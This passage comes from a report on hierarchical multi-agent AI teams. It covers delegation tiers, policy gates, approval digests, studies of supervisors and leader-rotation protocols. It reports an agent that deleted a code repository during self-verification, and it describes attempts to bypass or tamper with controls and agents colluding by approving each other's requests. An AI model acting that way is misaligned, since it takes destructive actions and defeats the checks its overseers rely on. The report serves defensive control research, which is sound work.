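where $R(A_j)$ is an agent's test results and $f$ turns them into a tier. If a lead in tier 4 delegates to a worker in tier 2, the chain is in tier 2 and can't take a job that requires tier 3. The worker must also hold the required tier in its own right before the lead can delegate to it. Without this rule, a lead could use its own standing to get work approved that an unqualified subordinate actually does, which Baxi calls tier laundering.

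Each tier caps the total budget an agent can have at stake across all its open contracts, so an agent can't get around the cap by taking many small jobs. Agents also have to retake the tests to keep their tier, because ratings fade over time.

Under Baxi's formula, no route has a higher tier than the lowest-rated agent on it. Baxi also argues that a group of agents with different weaknesses can never achieve more than its weakest member, however it routes a task, but this is too strong because the group can route the task around that member. The formula covers only recorded delegation, so a tier 2 agent can still send a tier 4 agent a misleading message, and the tier 4 agent may act on it with full privileges. Baxi has not tried the scheme in a simulation or a real market, and setting the thresholds would take a lot of testing.

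### Separating the proposal from the approval

Even a qualified agent with a valid chain can make a bad decision, which is the reason for separation of duties. Jing built a version of this for agents that run commands on a computer. It has four roles:

- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate compares the action with written rules. It allows it, refuses it, or asks a person, and if the person doesn't reply in time, that counts as a refusal.
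- The executor checks that the approval is genuine and carries out the action.
- The auditor goes through the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The gate is ordinary software with 17 rules, so it returns the same result for the same request whichever model sends it, and it uses no tokens. Jing assumed that the agent itself might be the attacker, and kept the gate, its rules and the log where the agent can't write to them.

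An approval applies only to the exact content that the gate examined. The gate computes a digest, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes, and the executor computes it again just before running the file. If the two digests differ, the executor refuses to run the file. Each approval works only once, and the executor itself records that it has been used. An agent therefore can't get a harmless file approved and then run an altered version, or reuse an old approval.

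Jing tested eight variants, from no controls to the full system, on 313 cases. The cases included 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a dangerous operation past the controls, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing rules file. These are the results for five of the variants. The attack figures cover only the 117 of the 122 bypass attempts that could have run.

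| Variant | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full four-role design | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a final check of the file's contents | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The final check of the contents made no difference to these attacks because it addresses tampering and reuse. It raised the share of blocked tampering and reuse attempts from 61.3% to 90.3%.

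The last big improvement came from the sandbox, an operating system feature that restricts where a program can write, rather than from separating the roles. Nearly a third of the attacks got past the four roles alone. The 7.7% figure is less reliable than it looks because Jing calculated it from a model of the sandbox. On the real sandbox, 5 of 66 attacks (7.6%) succeeded, but none of the five had been predicted to succeed. Better evidence comes from 88 operations that Jing ran with the real sandbox on and then off, 45 of which went through only when it was off.

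The sandbox wrongly blocked 6 of the 54 normal tasks (11.1%) after the gate had approved them, because the two had different lists of permitted folders. Making the lists match would probably prevent many of these refusals.

Running the tests also exposed four defects, none of which design review had found:

- A programming error made the system refuse two kinds of request every time. In the results this looked like extra caution.
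- An early version checked the description of an action but not the file that would run. In two of seven tests, a file altered after approval really did delete a decoy that Jing had put there. After the fix, none of the seven ran.
- An approval could be used again. The log showed nothing odd, and the problem came to light only when Jing tried a used approval a second time.
- The log lost records when several processes wrote to it at once. With two writers, 9.66% of records disappeared, with four 21.93%, and with eight 31.32%.

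Jing fixed the log by making processes write to it one at a time, which eliminated the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. Before the fix, the log had scored 100% for completeness because the main benchmark ran its cases one after another. A company with four invoice workers should test its log with all four running at the same time.

### When agents approve one another

Separation of duties may not work as well for agents as for people. According to Kovrr, a cyber-risk company, it works for people because they can't approve their own requests, whereas agents can do so by routing requests through each other. Several agents with modest permissions can also jointly do something that none of them is authorized to do, and a reviewer checking permissions one at a time wouldn't see anything wrong. Jing cites Kovrr's objection but doesn't study collusion between agents, so the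 results above don't address it.

This can happen without any agent being malicious. Suppose the invoice lead is trying to clear its queue and adds a note to the €18,400 proposal that the supplier has confirmed the new account number. The reviewer reads the note and approves. Two agents in two roles have handled the payment, as the rule requires, but the reviewer relied on the lead's note for the key fact, that the supplier had confirmed the account number.

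In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026), an engineer at IBM France, proposes dividing the facts behind a decision into two kinds. Attested facts come from, or are signed by, a component independent of the agent under review. Self-declared facts come from the agent itself and include its stated intentions, its reasons and any score it gives itself. An approval may rest only on attested facts, while self-declared facts can make the decision stricter but never more lenient.

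Goujon writes out such a rule for an agent that sets prices. A signed policy fixes the largest discount for each type of product. The software allows a discount only if it is within that maximum and an independent component has supplied the background data within the past minute. The agent also reports how well the discount fits the company's goals. If it reports a score below 0.85, or no score at all, a lower maximum applies. A high score does not raise the maximum set by the policy, so the agent has no reason to exaggerate.

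In Goujon's design, an action remains a proposal no matter how many agents agree on it. One component decides whether the policy allows the action, another issues a single-use token, and a third checks the token against the action before it is carried out. A lead agent that persuades the reviewer would still have to pass these checks, which persuasion does not affect. Some designs go further and separate making rules from carrying them out and judging breaches.

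This seems to be the right answer to the lead's note, but so far it is only a proposal. Goujon reports no measurements and describes the argument against collusion as heuristic. If a component that supplies the facts is compromised, the software will correctly apply the rules to false information. An attacker who compromises the component that makes the decision doesn't need to compromise anything else. The design also has to include someone or something that can establish the fact. For a new account number, that is probably a person who calls the supplier at a phone number already on file.

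### Spending limits along the invoice chain

For the invoice team, these methods can be combined into a spending limit at each link. Suppose the finance officer can authorize payments of up to €50,000 and grants the lead €25,000. The lead makes grants to the workers, and each agent also has a ceiling based on its own test results. The most that a worker can propose is the smallest figure anywhere on its chain:

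$$L=\min(\ell_{\text{officer}},\ \ell_{\text{lead}},\ b_{\text{lead}},\ \ell_{\text{worker}},\ b_{\text{worker}}),$$

where $\ell$ is the authority an agent or person has received and $b$ is an agent's own ceiling. If the lead's ceiling is €30,000, three of the workers might come out like this:

| Worker | Grant from the lead | Own ceiling | Most it can propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €25,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
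| B | €20,000 | €25,000 | €20,000 |
| C | €40,000 | €50,000 | €25,000 |

Worker A has been granted broad permissions but hasn't qualified to use them. The lead tried to grant Worker C permissions that the lead itself didn't have, so Worker C can't have all the permissions it qualified for.

The lead can't assign the €18,400 invoice to worker A, so it goes to worker B. The proposal is within B's limit, and the chain back to the finance officer is intact. The gate compares the account number with the supplier's record, which no agent can edit, and finds that they differ. Company policy sets the limit for an unconfirmed account at zero, and a note from the lead can't raise it. The gate therefore holds the payment until a clerk has phoned the supplier. When the clerk calls, the supplier says it has never heard of the new account.

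If the change had been genuine, the clerk would have recorded the confirmation and the reviewer could have approved the payment. The approval would cover this invoice, amount and account number. The executor would refuse to pay if any of these changed before the money went out, and would reject a second attempt to pay the same invoice.

Limits on individual agents don't solve Kovrr's second problem. If a supplier sends two €9,200 bills, the lead could give one to worker A and the other to worker B. Each worker would be within its limit, but the total would be more than A could have proposed alone. The gate therefore needs a running total for each supplier and for the team, and these totals require an accurate log. In Jing's test, a log with four processes writing at once lost more than a fifth of its records. A total based on that log would have let the team overspend unnoticed.

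None of these limits would stop an €18,400 payment to a real supplier's usual account for goods that never arrived. The reviewer has the authority to block that payment, but it has to check the delivery record first, and permissions can't ensure that it checks carefully.

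## How well supervising agents review and correct work

A supervising agent has to reach a decision from what its subordinates report, and it may have to send their work back for revision. Two groups of researchers tested these tasks separately in 2026. In the first experiment, supervisors often followed a poorly argued majority. In the second, the revisions that supervisors ordered made the work slightly worse.

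### How supervisors use the reports they receive

A supervisor's decision doesn't reveal how the supervisor reached it. If three of the four invoice workers recommend a payment and the lead agrees, the lead may have studied their reasons or only counted them. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with RI-Bench, a benchmark that keeps the case the same, changes one property of the subordinates' material, and checks whether the supervisor's output responds as it should. "RI" stands for role integrity, which means carrying out a role's duties toward the material subordinates supply.

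Xie and colleagues chose three institutions whose rules give a senior person a clear duty of this kind:

- The duty to weigh comes from ICLR, a machine learning conference. An area chair reads the reviews of a paper and recommends a decision, and a program chair makes it. Both should go by the strength of the reviewers' arguments, however many reviewers are on each side.
- The duty to verify comes from the US Supreme Court, where a judge should check what the lawyers assert against the record of the case.
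- The duty to relay comes from the UK Parliament. The chair of a committee should report what witnesses said together with the limits they placed on it.

Eight models played the senior roles in 12,392 episodes. They could list, search and read the files for a case but not change them. Each case ran under a plain prompt, which gave only the role's title and task, and under a second prompt that also listed the role's duties. For example, the program chair's duties included overriding an area chair who had only counted votes.

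For the peer-review test, Xie and colleagues had a model write new reviews of 118 real papers. Specific reviews cited the paper's content, while generic ones used only stock phrases. In the control version, three specific reviews supported the conference's real decision and one generic review opposed it. In the adversarial version, three generic reviews opposed the real decision and one specific review supported it. A chair that only counts votes would therefore match the real decision in the control version but not in the adversarial one.

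For the court test, the researchers misstated one procedural fact in one side's argument, usually what the lower court had decided, and left the record correct. For the parliamentary test, they rewrote a headline claim from each of two opposing witnesses to include two limitations, such as a small sample or a restriction to one region. The chair failed if its report cited the claim without either limitation.

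The judges repeated the planted error as fact in only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), but the chairs did much worse. In each pair of figures below, the first comes from the plain prompt and the second from the prompt that lists the duties.

| Model | Followed the generic majority | Dropped both limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% → 19% | 20% → 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% → 25% | 34% → 25% |
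| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% → 29% | 48% → 29% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% → 33% | 57% → 34% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% → 27% | 60% → 61% |
| All eight models | 48% → 28% | 47% → 33% |

### What the majority result means

The 48% overstates the majority's influence, because a chair can disagree with the conference's decision for its own reasons. Xie and colleagues measured how often this happens by showing the agents the paper without reviews or rebuttal. The agents disagreed with the real decision 31% of the time. An agent that ignored the reviews would therefore seem to follow the generic majority in 31% of cases, so only the other 17 percentage points reflect the reviews. The excess over the no-review rate was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3.

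When the prompt included the duties, the chairs followed the generic majority less often (28%) than their reading of the paper alone would predict (34%). Some of this was probably overcorrection, because agreement with the majority also fell in the control version, where the majority had the specific arguments. It fell from 99% to 91%, and for GPT-5.6 Luna from 97% to 83%. The prompt seems to have made some chairs warier of majorities in general.

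Removing every numeric score from the reviews made chairs follow the majority only 3 points less often, so they were reacting to the text. When two specific reviews opposed two generic ones, chairs favored the specific side more than the paper alone would predict, whichever way those reviews argued. A larger generic majority could outweigh this preference. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, chairs followed a generic majority of 2 to 1 in 28% of cases, 3 to 1 in 53%, and 4 to 1 in 62%.

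The program chair made almost no difference. Under the plain prompt, its decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 adversarial episodes. Xie and colleagues conclude that the area chair's response to the majority carries over to the program chair's decision. The count alone doesn't show whether the program chair deferred to the recommendation or reached the same view itself from the same paper, reviews and rebuttal. Even when the prompt told it to decide independently, it agreed in 891 of 939 episodes, and a single model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accounted for 28 of the 48 disagreements.

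Under either explanation, a company that adds a second approver for safety gets less protection than it expects. An auditor that reads the same invoice and the reviewer's note will probably agree with the reviewer. The auditor would be more useful if it had evidence the reviewer hasn't seen, such as the bank's record of who owns the account.

### Caught errors and lost caveats

The 2.9% court result is less impressive than it looks, because the correct fact was in the record and the models may have remembered the cases, which are public. The judges also rarely pointed out the error. Under the plain prompt, 86% of rulings stated the correct fact without mentioning that a lawyer had got it wrong, and only 9% named the error and rejected it. Listing the duties raised that share to 25% overall, and from 53% to 84% for Claude Opus 5. If an invoice lead corrects a worker's figure without saying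 so, the company pays the right amount but doesn't find out that the worker is misreading invoices.

Lost limitations could do more damage. A worker might report that the supplier confirmed the new account by email, but that the worker couldn't verify who sent it. If the lead tells the reviewer only that the supplier confirmed the account, the reviewer won't know the fact that should have stopped the payment. Committee chairs lost fewer limitations when the prompt listed the duties. Among the 723 claims that chairs cited under both prompts, the loss rate fell from 46% to 33%, so the improvement wasn't only due to the chairs citing more claims when given the list.

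These percentages depend on who labels the reports. An automatic scorer produced them, and three people then labeled a sample of 100 reports. Their majority vote gave the same rate as the scorer for that sample, 47%, but their individual rates ranged from 14% to 85%. By one annotator's labels, listing the duties made no difference in either the court or the parliamentary test. Xie and colleagues therefore use the figures to compare models and prompts, not as absolute rates. In the court sample, the human majority confirmed only 5 of the 15 cases in which the scorer flagged a judge as having adopted the error, so the true adoption rate may be even lower.

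It is also unclear whether following the generic majority was a mistake. Two machine learning specialists checked the reviews of four papers. Both found that the lone dissenter's individual points were accurate more often than the majority's. But when they judged the reviews as a whole, one thought the majority was better grounded on all four papers, and the other thought so on three. The sample is small, but it is enough to make "failure" too strong a word for some of the decisions to follow the majority.

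The study's largest gap is that it has no comparison without a hierarchy. A single agent with no title or subordinates might have followed the majority just as often after reading the same four reviews. RI-Bench therefore can't show that seniority causes the behavior it observed in senior agents.

A company has a reason to test its reviewer on reviewing. GLM-5.3 ranked third among the eight models on a general index of ability but last on role integrity under the plain prompt. The harness can also affect how much a change to the prompt helps. On a set of hard cases, listing the duties raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's combined score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.26 in one harness and by 0.02 in another.

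### When a supervisor orders a revision

Agachan and colleagues tested the other act, sending work back, with the two teams described earlier. Only the hierarchical team's manager could require a worker to revise, up to twice per run. Both teams had a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a critic, and wrote business reports on gaming laptops using product specifications and customer reviews. Each team wrote one report on each of 43 laptops, for a total of 86 runs. For each laptop, the same models filled the same roles in both teams.

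Five models then scored the reports from 1 to 5. Clarity covered structure, coherence and conciseness, and utility covered the recommendations, the analysis of causes and the strategic depth. The flat team did better on both. Agachan and colleagues express the gap as

$$d=\frac{\text{mean of the 43 paired differences}}{\text{standard deviation of those differences}},$$

which was 0.42 for utility and 0.34 for clarity. In plain terms, each gap was about a tenth of a point. The hierarchical team also used 51.5% more tokens.

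The reports were about the same length, but those from the hierarchical team contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". The extra hedging came in during revision, since the hierarchical writer's first draft did not differ measurably from the flat team's report in hedging, vocabulary or length. When told to revise, the writer mostly left its analysis alone and softened its claims. The typical revision kept 88% of the previous text, but the second draft had about two more hedges per thousand words than the first.

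Each revision was also associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity. This evidence is weaker because managers chose which work to send back and may have chosen the worst. Leaving out the three runs in which a manager asked for a third revision halves the drop. In the 11 hierarchical runs with no revisions, the reports scored slightly higher than the flat team's, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

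The two managers differed in what they read as well as in the authority link. The hierarchical manager read the team's entire shared record after every step, while the flat manager read only the latest piece of work. The overall comparison therefore does not fully isolate the effect of the authority link, and the comparison of successive drafts is better evidence.

It is less clear whether the hedging was a fault. A claim about why a laptop overheats arguably should include a "may" if it is based on a handful of customer reviews. Xie and colleagues counted it as a failure when a chair dropped a witness's caveats, but here the judges gave lower marks to reports with more caveats. Under the scoring guide, only reports with no filler words could get full marks for conciseness, which may have penalized careful wording as well as padding. Agachan and colleagues acknowledge that their word list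 can't distinguish honest uncertainty from evasion.

The human comparison was also inconclusive. Two people compared the reports on 20 of the laptops without knowing which team had written which. Excluding ties, they preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices, and one of them usually preferred the hierarchical team's. The utility result is more reliable than the clarity result because each of the five judging models favored the flat team on utility.

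### Whether the supervisor can check the work

Agachan and colleagues argue that authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work, and reduces it when the manager can only give an opinion. Their experiment can't confirm the first claim, because the manager had almost nothing to fix. The checkable part of each report was the laptop's specifications, and 85 of the 86 reports had all of them right.

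A study of programming agents comes closer to a test. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of getting an agent's work checked, using seven models and two sets of tasks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. These are the average gains for three of the approaches, in percentage points of tasks solved, with the cost relative to a run without the extra check:

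| Approach | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent at the start to verify its work | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Reject the finished work and tell the agent to continue | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 |
| Have a separate critic run its own checks and report | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

The critic started with a fresh context and the task description. It could run the program but couldn't edit anything. It reported its findings, and the original agent made the repairs. This supports the first half of the argument, since the critic had something to check and gave that agent a specific fault to fix.

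The evidence supports the second half of the claim less well. A bare rejection, which doesn't say what is wrong, also raised the scores, though at a higher cost. This is probably because a programming agent that has to keep working can run the tests itself, whereas the laptop writer couldn't test its claims about strategy. So verification matters, but the worker can sometimes do it when the supervisor doesn't.

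Telling an agent to verify its own work also has risks. In one run, an agent with this instruction deleted a code repository to prepare for another test, lost a component it needed, and failed a task that it passed without the instruction.

A supervisor may not need an answer key, either. Zhang and colleagues also set 18 visual tasks, such as making a playable game, and had people compare the results without knowing which ones a critic had reviewed. The raters preferred the reviewed versions by 13 to 24 percentage points. A critic can open a game and find that a button doesn't work, even though no automatic test can grade the game's appearance.

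Writing can benefit in the same way if the feedback is specific. *AutoSupervision* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 revised 10 scientific papers twice in response to human reviewers' concerns. Between the two revisions, a supervisor judged whether the first had addressed each concern. Without that feedback, GPT-5.5 fixed some problems but introduced many more new ones. This suggests that supervisors should identify specific faults when they order a revision. However, the sample was small, and both conditions included a second revision, so the test doesn't show whether stopping after the first would have been better.

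*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that cross-checking reduced errors by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where the outputs were structured numbers and easy to verify. The average covers both teams in which a lead agent checked the work and teams of equals who challenged each other's answers. The two kinds of team performed about equally well on the tasks overall, with success rates of 46.3% for teams with a lead and 47.7% for teams of equals.

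A simple model shows how much a checker could be worth. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) assumes that $n$ workers make independent errors, each with probability $p$, that a supervisor catches a fixed share $c$ of them, and that one surviving error spoils the result. The chance of failure is then

$$P=1-\big(1-p(1-c)\big)^n.$$

If four invoice workers each err 5% of the time, the chance that at least one error remains is 18.5% with no checking and 3.9% if the supervisor catches 80% of errors. This calculation rests on the weak assumption that the supervisor catches the same share of every kind of error. In RI-Bench, the same models let through almost none of the planted factual errors but lost nearly half of the witnesses' caveats, so a catch rate measured on wrong totals would be a poor guide to how often a supervisor notices missing warnings.

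### Why flat and hierarchical comparisons disagree

In *OrgAgent*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) organized agents like a company and got much better results from this hierarchy than from a flat version. In the hierarchy, three executive agents plan the work and choose which other agents to use. A drafter writes an answer, with a reviewer and a specialist if needed, and a final layer puts the answer into the required form. In the flat version, the executives, drafter, reviewer and others discuss the question as equals.

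Wang and colleagues compared a hierarchy with a flat team using three models and three sets of questions, and the hierarchy scored higher in seven of the nine comparisons. On SQuAD 2.0, which has questions about a supplied passage, GPT-OSS-120B scored 63.1 in the hierarchy, 31.1 in the flat team and 26.6 alone. The flat team scored higher with two of the three models on MuSR, which requires reasoning about long stories. GPT-OSS-120B scored 69.0 on MuSR in the flat team and 59.5 in the hierarchy.

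Part of the SQuAD gain came from declining to answer questions that have no answer in the passage. Single agents always answered these questions, and flat teams nearly always did. Hierarchical teams declined between 19% and 37% of them under the standard setting, so they still answered most of them.

The scoring may also have favored the hierarchy. The F1 score for each question combines precision, the share of the words in the answer that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct words that the answer includes:

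$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

If the correct answer is "1945", a reply of "It ended in 1945" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. A final layer that trims answers to the required form can raise this score without improving the reasoning. Wang and colleagues don't report how much of the gain came from such trimming.

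Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, found that flat teams beat hierarchical ones by an average of 5.26 percentage points on questions about common sense, social situations and hate speech. The difference was statistically significant on only two of the four question sets. The flat teams debated and then voted, while in the hierarchical teams a leader made the final choice and could overrule everyone else. All the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a poor leader could easily reject a good majority answer.

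Agachan and colleagues suggest that hierarchy does well on tasks with short, verifiable answers. The questions in this last study also have short answers and an answer key, but only the researcher can see the key, not the leader. A reviewer working on SQuAD can check whether the passage supports the answer, but on a common-sense question it has no passage to check, and its opinion is no better than the opinions it overrules.

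Financial documents are a case where the evidence is at hand. Kulkarni and Kulkarni (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing*, had agents extract 25 items, such as revenue and board size, from 10,000 company filings. The supervisor in their hierarchical design sends an item back if the worker's confidence is below 0.85. With the best of the five models, the results were as follows:

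| Design | F1 | Cost per document |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of agents | 0.903 | $0.187 |
| Supervisor, no second attempts | 0.908 | $0.214 |
| Supervisor with second attempts | 0.929 | $0.261 |
| Repeated checking and correction | 0.943 | $0.430 |

Most of the supervisor's benefit came from sending work back, which did harm in the laptop reports. A worker can find the right number by rereading a filing, but a writer told to improve a strategy section has no new facts to use. When a filing was ambiguous, repeated correction could lead the agents to alternate between two readings and settle on the less likely one. Ambiguous wording accounted for 39.3% of that design's errors.

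Kulkarni and Kulkarni, who tested models from 2024, say that a cheaper version of the supervised design recovers 89% of the accuracy gained by repeated correction. Their reported scores put it at about half: repeated correction raised the score from 0.903 to 0.943, while the cheaper version reached 0.924.

Set side by side, the studies mostly fit the idea that a supervisor needs something to check against:

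| Study | Task | Better result | Evidence available to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Questions about supplied passages | Hierarchy | The passage |
| Kulkarni and Kulkarni | Extracting facts from filings | Supervisor, compared with a fixed sequence | The filing |
| Agachan and colleagues | Business reports | Flat | Product data, but little to test the strategy against |
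| Muralidharan and colleagues | Common-sense and social questions | Flat | None beyond the question |

The pattern has exceptions. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), agents had to fulfill production orders despite equipment faults, a result that is easy to verify. A team with an orchestrator succeeded in 87% of runs, while a team of equals and a single agent each succeeded in 93%. In its failed runs, the orchestrator recognized that something was wrong but kept passing work between the assembly and inspection agents, and never worked out that it should switch to another machine. The team of equals solved only half the runs in which information about a fault had to pass through several agents.

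"Flat" also means different things in these studies, which helps explain their contradictory findings on resource use. Wang and colleagues' flat team was a discussion among seven agents, and replacing it with a hierarchy that used only the agents it needed saved 46% to 79% of the tokens. The flat team in the laptop study already worked in a fixed order, so a hierarchy could only add steps.

How much supervision helps also depends on how well the agents perform without it. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) measured how much an orchestrator improved agents that answer questions about data. The lower an agent's accuracy without one, the larger the gain (a correlation of −0.65). Three of the four largest gains, all between 37 and 47 percentage points, came on tests where GPT-5.5 working alone had answered 89% to 99% of the questions without looking anything up. The orchestrator helped mainly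 by getting the model to look things up, so an agent that already investigates well has less to gain.

Another possibility is that hierarchies do better only because they use more computing. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested this by giving a single agent the same spending budget as an orchestrated team. The extra spending helped the single agent on most of four tasks, but the researchers still credit part of the team's advantage to its organization. However, the team's helpers also drew on different models' strengths, so this test didn't isolate the effect of organization either.

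### The chief executive that made no difference

Anthropic's game-building experiment, mentioned earlier, is the main null result, but it provides little evidence about review. Anthropic prompted the other agents to take assignments from the chief executive, but doesn't describe giving the chief executive any power to reject their work. The games also ran at unplayable speeds and had incomprehensible interfaces, so a modest benefit from better organization would have been hard to see.

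The choice of model made a visible difference, but the prompt did not. In groups of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were merged into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes merged, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got its changes merged. Appointing a manager to assign more work won't help if the agents can't combine the work they do.

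### Strong planners and cheaper workers

Companies also use hierarchy to save money, by having an expensive model plan the work and cheaper ones carry it out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* gives Anthropic's figures for this arrangement on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Claude Fable 5 directing Sonnet 5 workers achieved 96% of the performance of Fable 5 alone, at 46% of the cost.

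Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* describes the reverse arrangement, in which a cheaper model does the whole task and consults a stronger one, the advisor, when it reaches a decision it can't handle. The advisor reads the shared context and replies with a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. It never uses tools or writes anything the user sees. It also doesn't review finished work unless the cheaper model requests it, so it can't catch a mistake that the cheaper model hasn't detected.

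The podcast SuperDataScience relays Anthropic's results for this version on 482 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 alone | 75% | $0.75 |
| Sonnet 5 advised by Fable 5 | 84% | $1.40 |
| Fable 5 alone | 92% | over $2 |

Anthropic describes the middle row as about 92% of Fable 5's performance at 63% of the cost. The gap looks larger when measured by failures, because the advised team failed on 16% of tasks, twice the 8% rate of Fable 5 alone. Neither comparison includes a flat team at the same price, so the figures show that mixing models can save money but not what the authority link contributes.

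For the invoice team, twice as many failures could cost far more than the team saved on computing, since a settled payment can't be recovered. Cheaper models could still read the invoices if the reviewer returned a proposal only for a stated reason, such as an account number that doesn't match the supplier's record. A stronger model could then make the second attempt. When Kulkarni and Kulkarni tested retries on their filings, using a stronger model was slightly more accurate than retrying at the same level (0.931 against 0.929) and slightly cheaper, at $0.258 per document.

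## How the leading role is rotated

In the experiments on review, each supervisor kept its position to the end, however badly it performed. A team can instead rotate the role among its agents on a schedule, at random or after a failure. Rotation lets another agent take over if the leader crashes, and a short term might limit the harm done by a leader that is dishonest or bad at the job. It can also separate agents that have worked together for a long time, such as a worker and the reviewer of its invoices, because they may start to favor each other.

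Each purpose calls for a different design. To replace a crashed leader, the other agents only have to detect that it has stopped responding. To limit a bad leader, they need a way to remove it that it can't block. Separating a reviewer from an agent it has grown too close to means reassigning reviewers, and the lead can stay the same. Engineers solved much of the crash and bad-leader problems years ago for computers that keep copies of the same records.

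### When the leader goes silent

Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, describe Raft, a method for keeping identical logs on several servers. One server leads. It takes every request, copies it to the others and tells them when they can safely act on it. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader, and replaces a leader as follows:

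1. The leader sends regular heartbeats, short messages that show it is still running.
2. A server that hears nothing for a while assumes the leader has failed. Each server picks its own waiting time at random, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds. The first to run out of patience raises the term number by one, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.
3. Each server votes for at most one candidate per term, and refuses any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own.
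4. A candidate with votes from a majority of all the servers leads the new term. If the vote splits, the term ends without a leader and the servers try again.

The random waits make split votes rare, because one server usually times out well before the rest. If an old leader loses its connection and comes back, its messages carry an outdated term number, so the other servers reject them. The old leader steps down when it sees the newer number. In the invoice team, this would prevent a returning lead from assigning invoices that its successor has already given out.

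The refusal in step 3 protects finished work. An entry in the log becomes final only after a majority of servers have stored it, and a new leader needs votes from a majority. Any two majorities share at least one server, and that server won't vote for a candidate that lacks the entry. A new leader therefore already has every final entry and doesn't need to retrieve any from the other servers.

Raft's leaders normally serve until they fail, and Ongaro and Ousterhout assume that servers fail by stopping. Under these rules, an agent leading invoice processing would stay in charge indefinitely if it sent its heartbeats on time while directing payments to a fraudster.

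### When the leader may be lying

A Byzantine agent may behave in any way, including sending false or contradictory messages. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) showed that a group of computers could tolerate such members at a practical speed. The test file system ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one. The method, PBFT, also uses numbered terms, called views. The leader of view $v$ is machine number $v \bmod n$, where $n$ is the size of the group, so leadership rotates in a fixed order without an election.

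The group has to be large enough to outvote its bad members. If up to $f$ of the $n$ machines are bad, the group must be able to act after hearing from only $n-f$, because the bad ones may never reply. But the silent machines may be honest ones with slow connections, in which case $f$ of the replies come from bad machines. The honest replies still have to outnumber them:

$$(n-f)-f>f,\quad\text{so}\quad n\ge 3f+1.$$

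A group of seven can tolerate $f=2$ bad members. Its quorum, the number of agents that must agree before a decision counts, is $2f+1=5$. Any two quorums share at least three members. At most two of these are bad, so at least one is honest and won't support two contradictory decisions.

PBFT changes leaders when work stalls. Each machine starts a timer when it receives a request. If the timer runs out before the group has carried out the request, the machine stops following the leader and calls for the next view. The next leader takes over once it and $2f$ others have made this call, where $f$ is the number of faulty machines the group can tolerate. Each call includes signed proof of the work its sender has already accepted, and the new leader must carry that work forward. The waiting time doubles after each failed change, so an honest but slow leader eventually gets enough time. Faulty machines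 can't remove a good leader by themselves, because a change takes calls from at least $f+1$ machines.

A bad leader can still stay in place for a long time by responding promptly. Castro and Liskov also point out that a leader might send the same wrong value to everyone. The others then need a fixed rule for judging the value from their own records. In the invoice team, a quorum would stop a lead from telling two workers different things, but if all seven agents had copied a wrong account number from the same forged invoice, it would not stop the payment unless they also checked the number against the supplier's record.

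PBFT keeps a leader for as long as requests go through. HotStuff, a later protocol, changes the leader for every decision, as *Reaching Consensus in the Byzantine Empire* (2022) explains. Its designers intended it for blockchains, where frequent changes keep dishonest members from writing too much of the shared record. Changing leaders used to require a lot of communication. According to *HotStuff* (2018), a new leader in this protocol can reach a decision with no more communication than the old one, though each view takes one extra phase of messages.

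### Terms for agents that reason

These protocols rely on machines that give identical answers to identical requests. Language models don't answer this consistently, and they also change their answers after reading each other's. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents first answer a math question with 17, 17 and 13. A vote at that point would choose 17, but after the agents exchange their reasoning, the majority moves to 13, which is correct.

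The Aegean protocol keeps Raft's terms and elections and adds rounds of discussion within each term. The leader sends out the task, collects answers from a majority of the agents and sends that set to everyone. Each agent revises its answer, and the leader collects a new set. The designer decides how many agents must agree and for how many rounds in a row. If both numbers are two, the group in the example finishes in the third round, after the answer 13 has held its majority twice.

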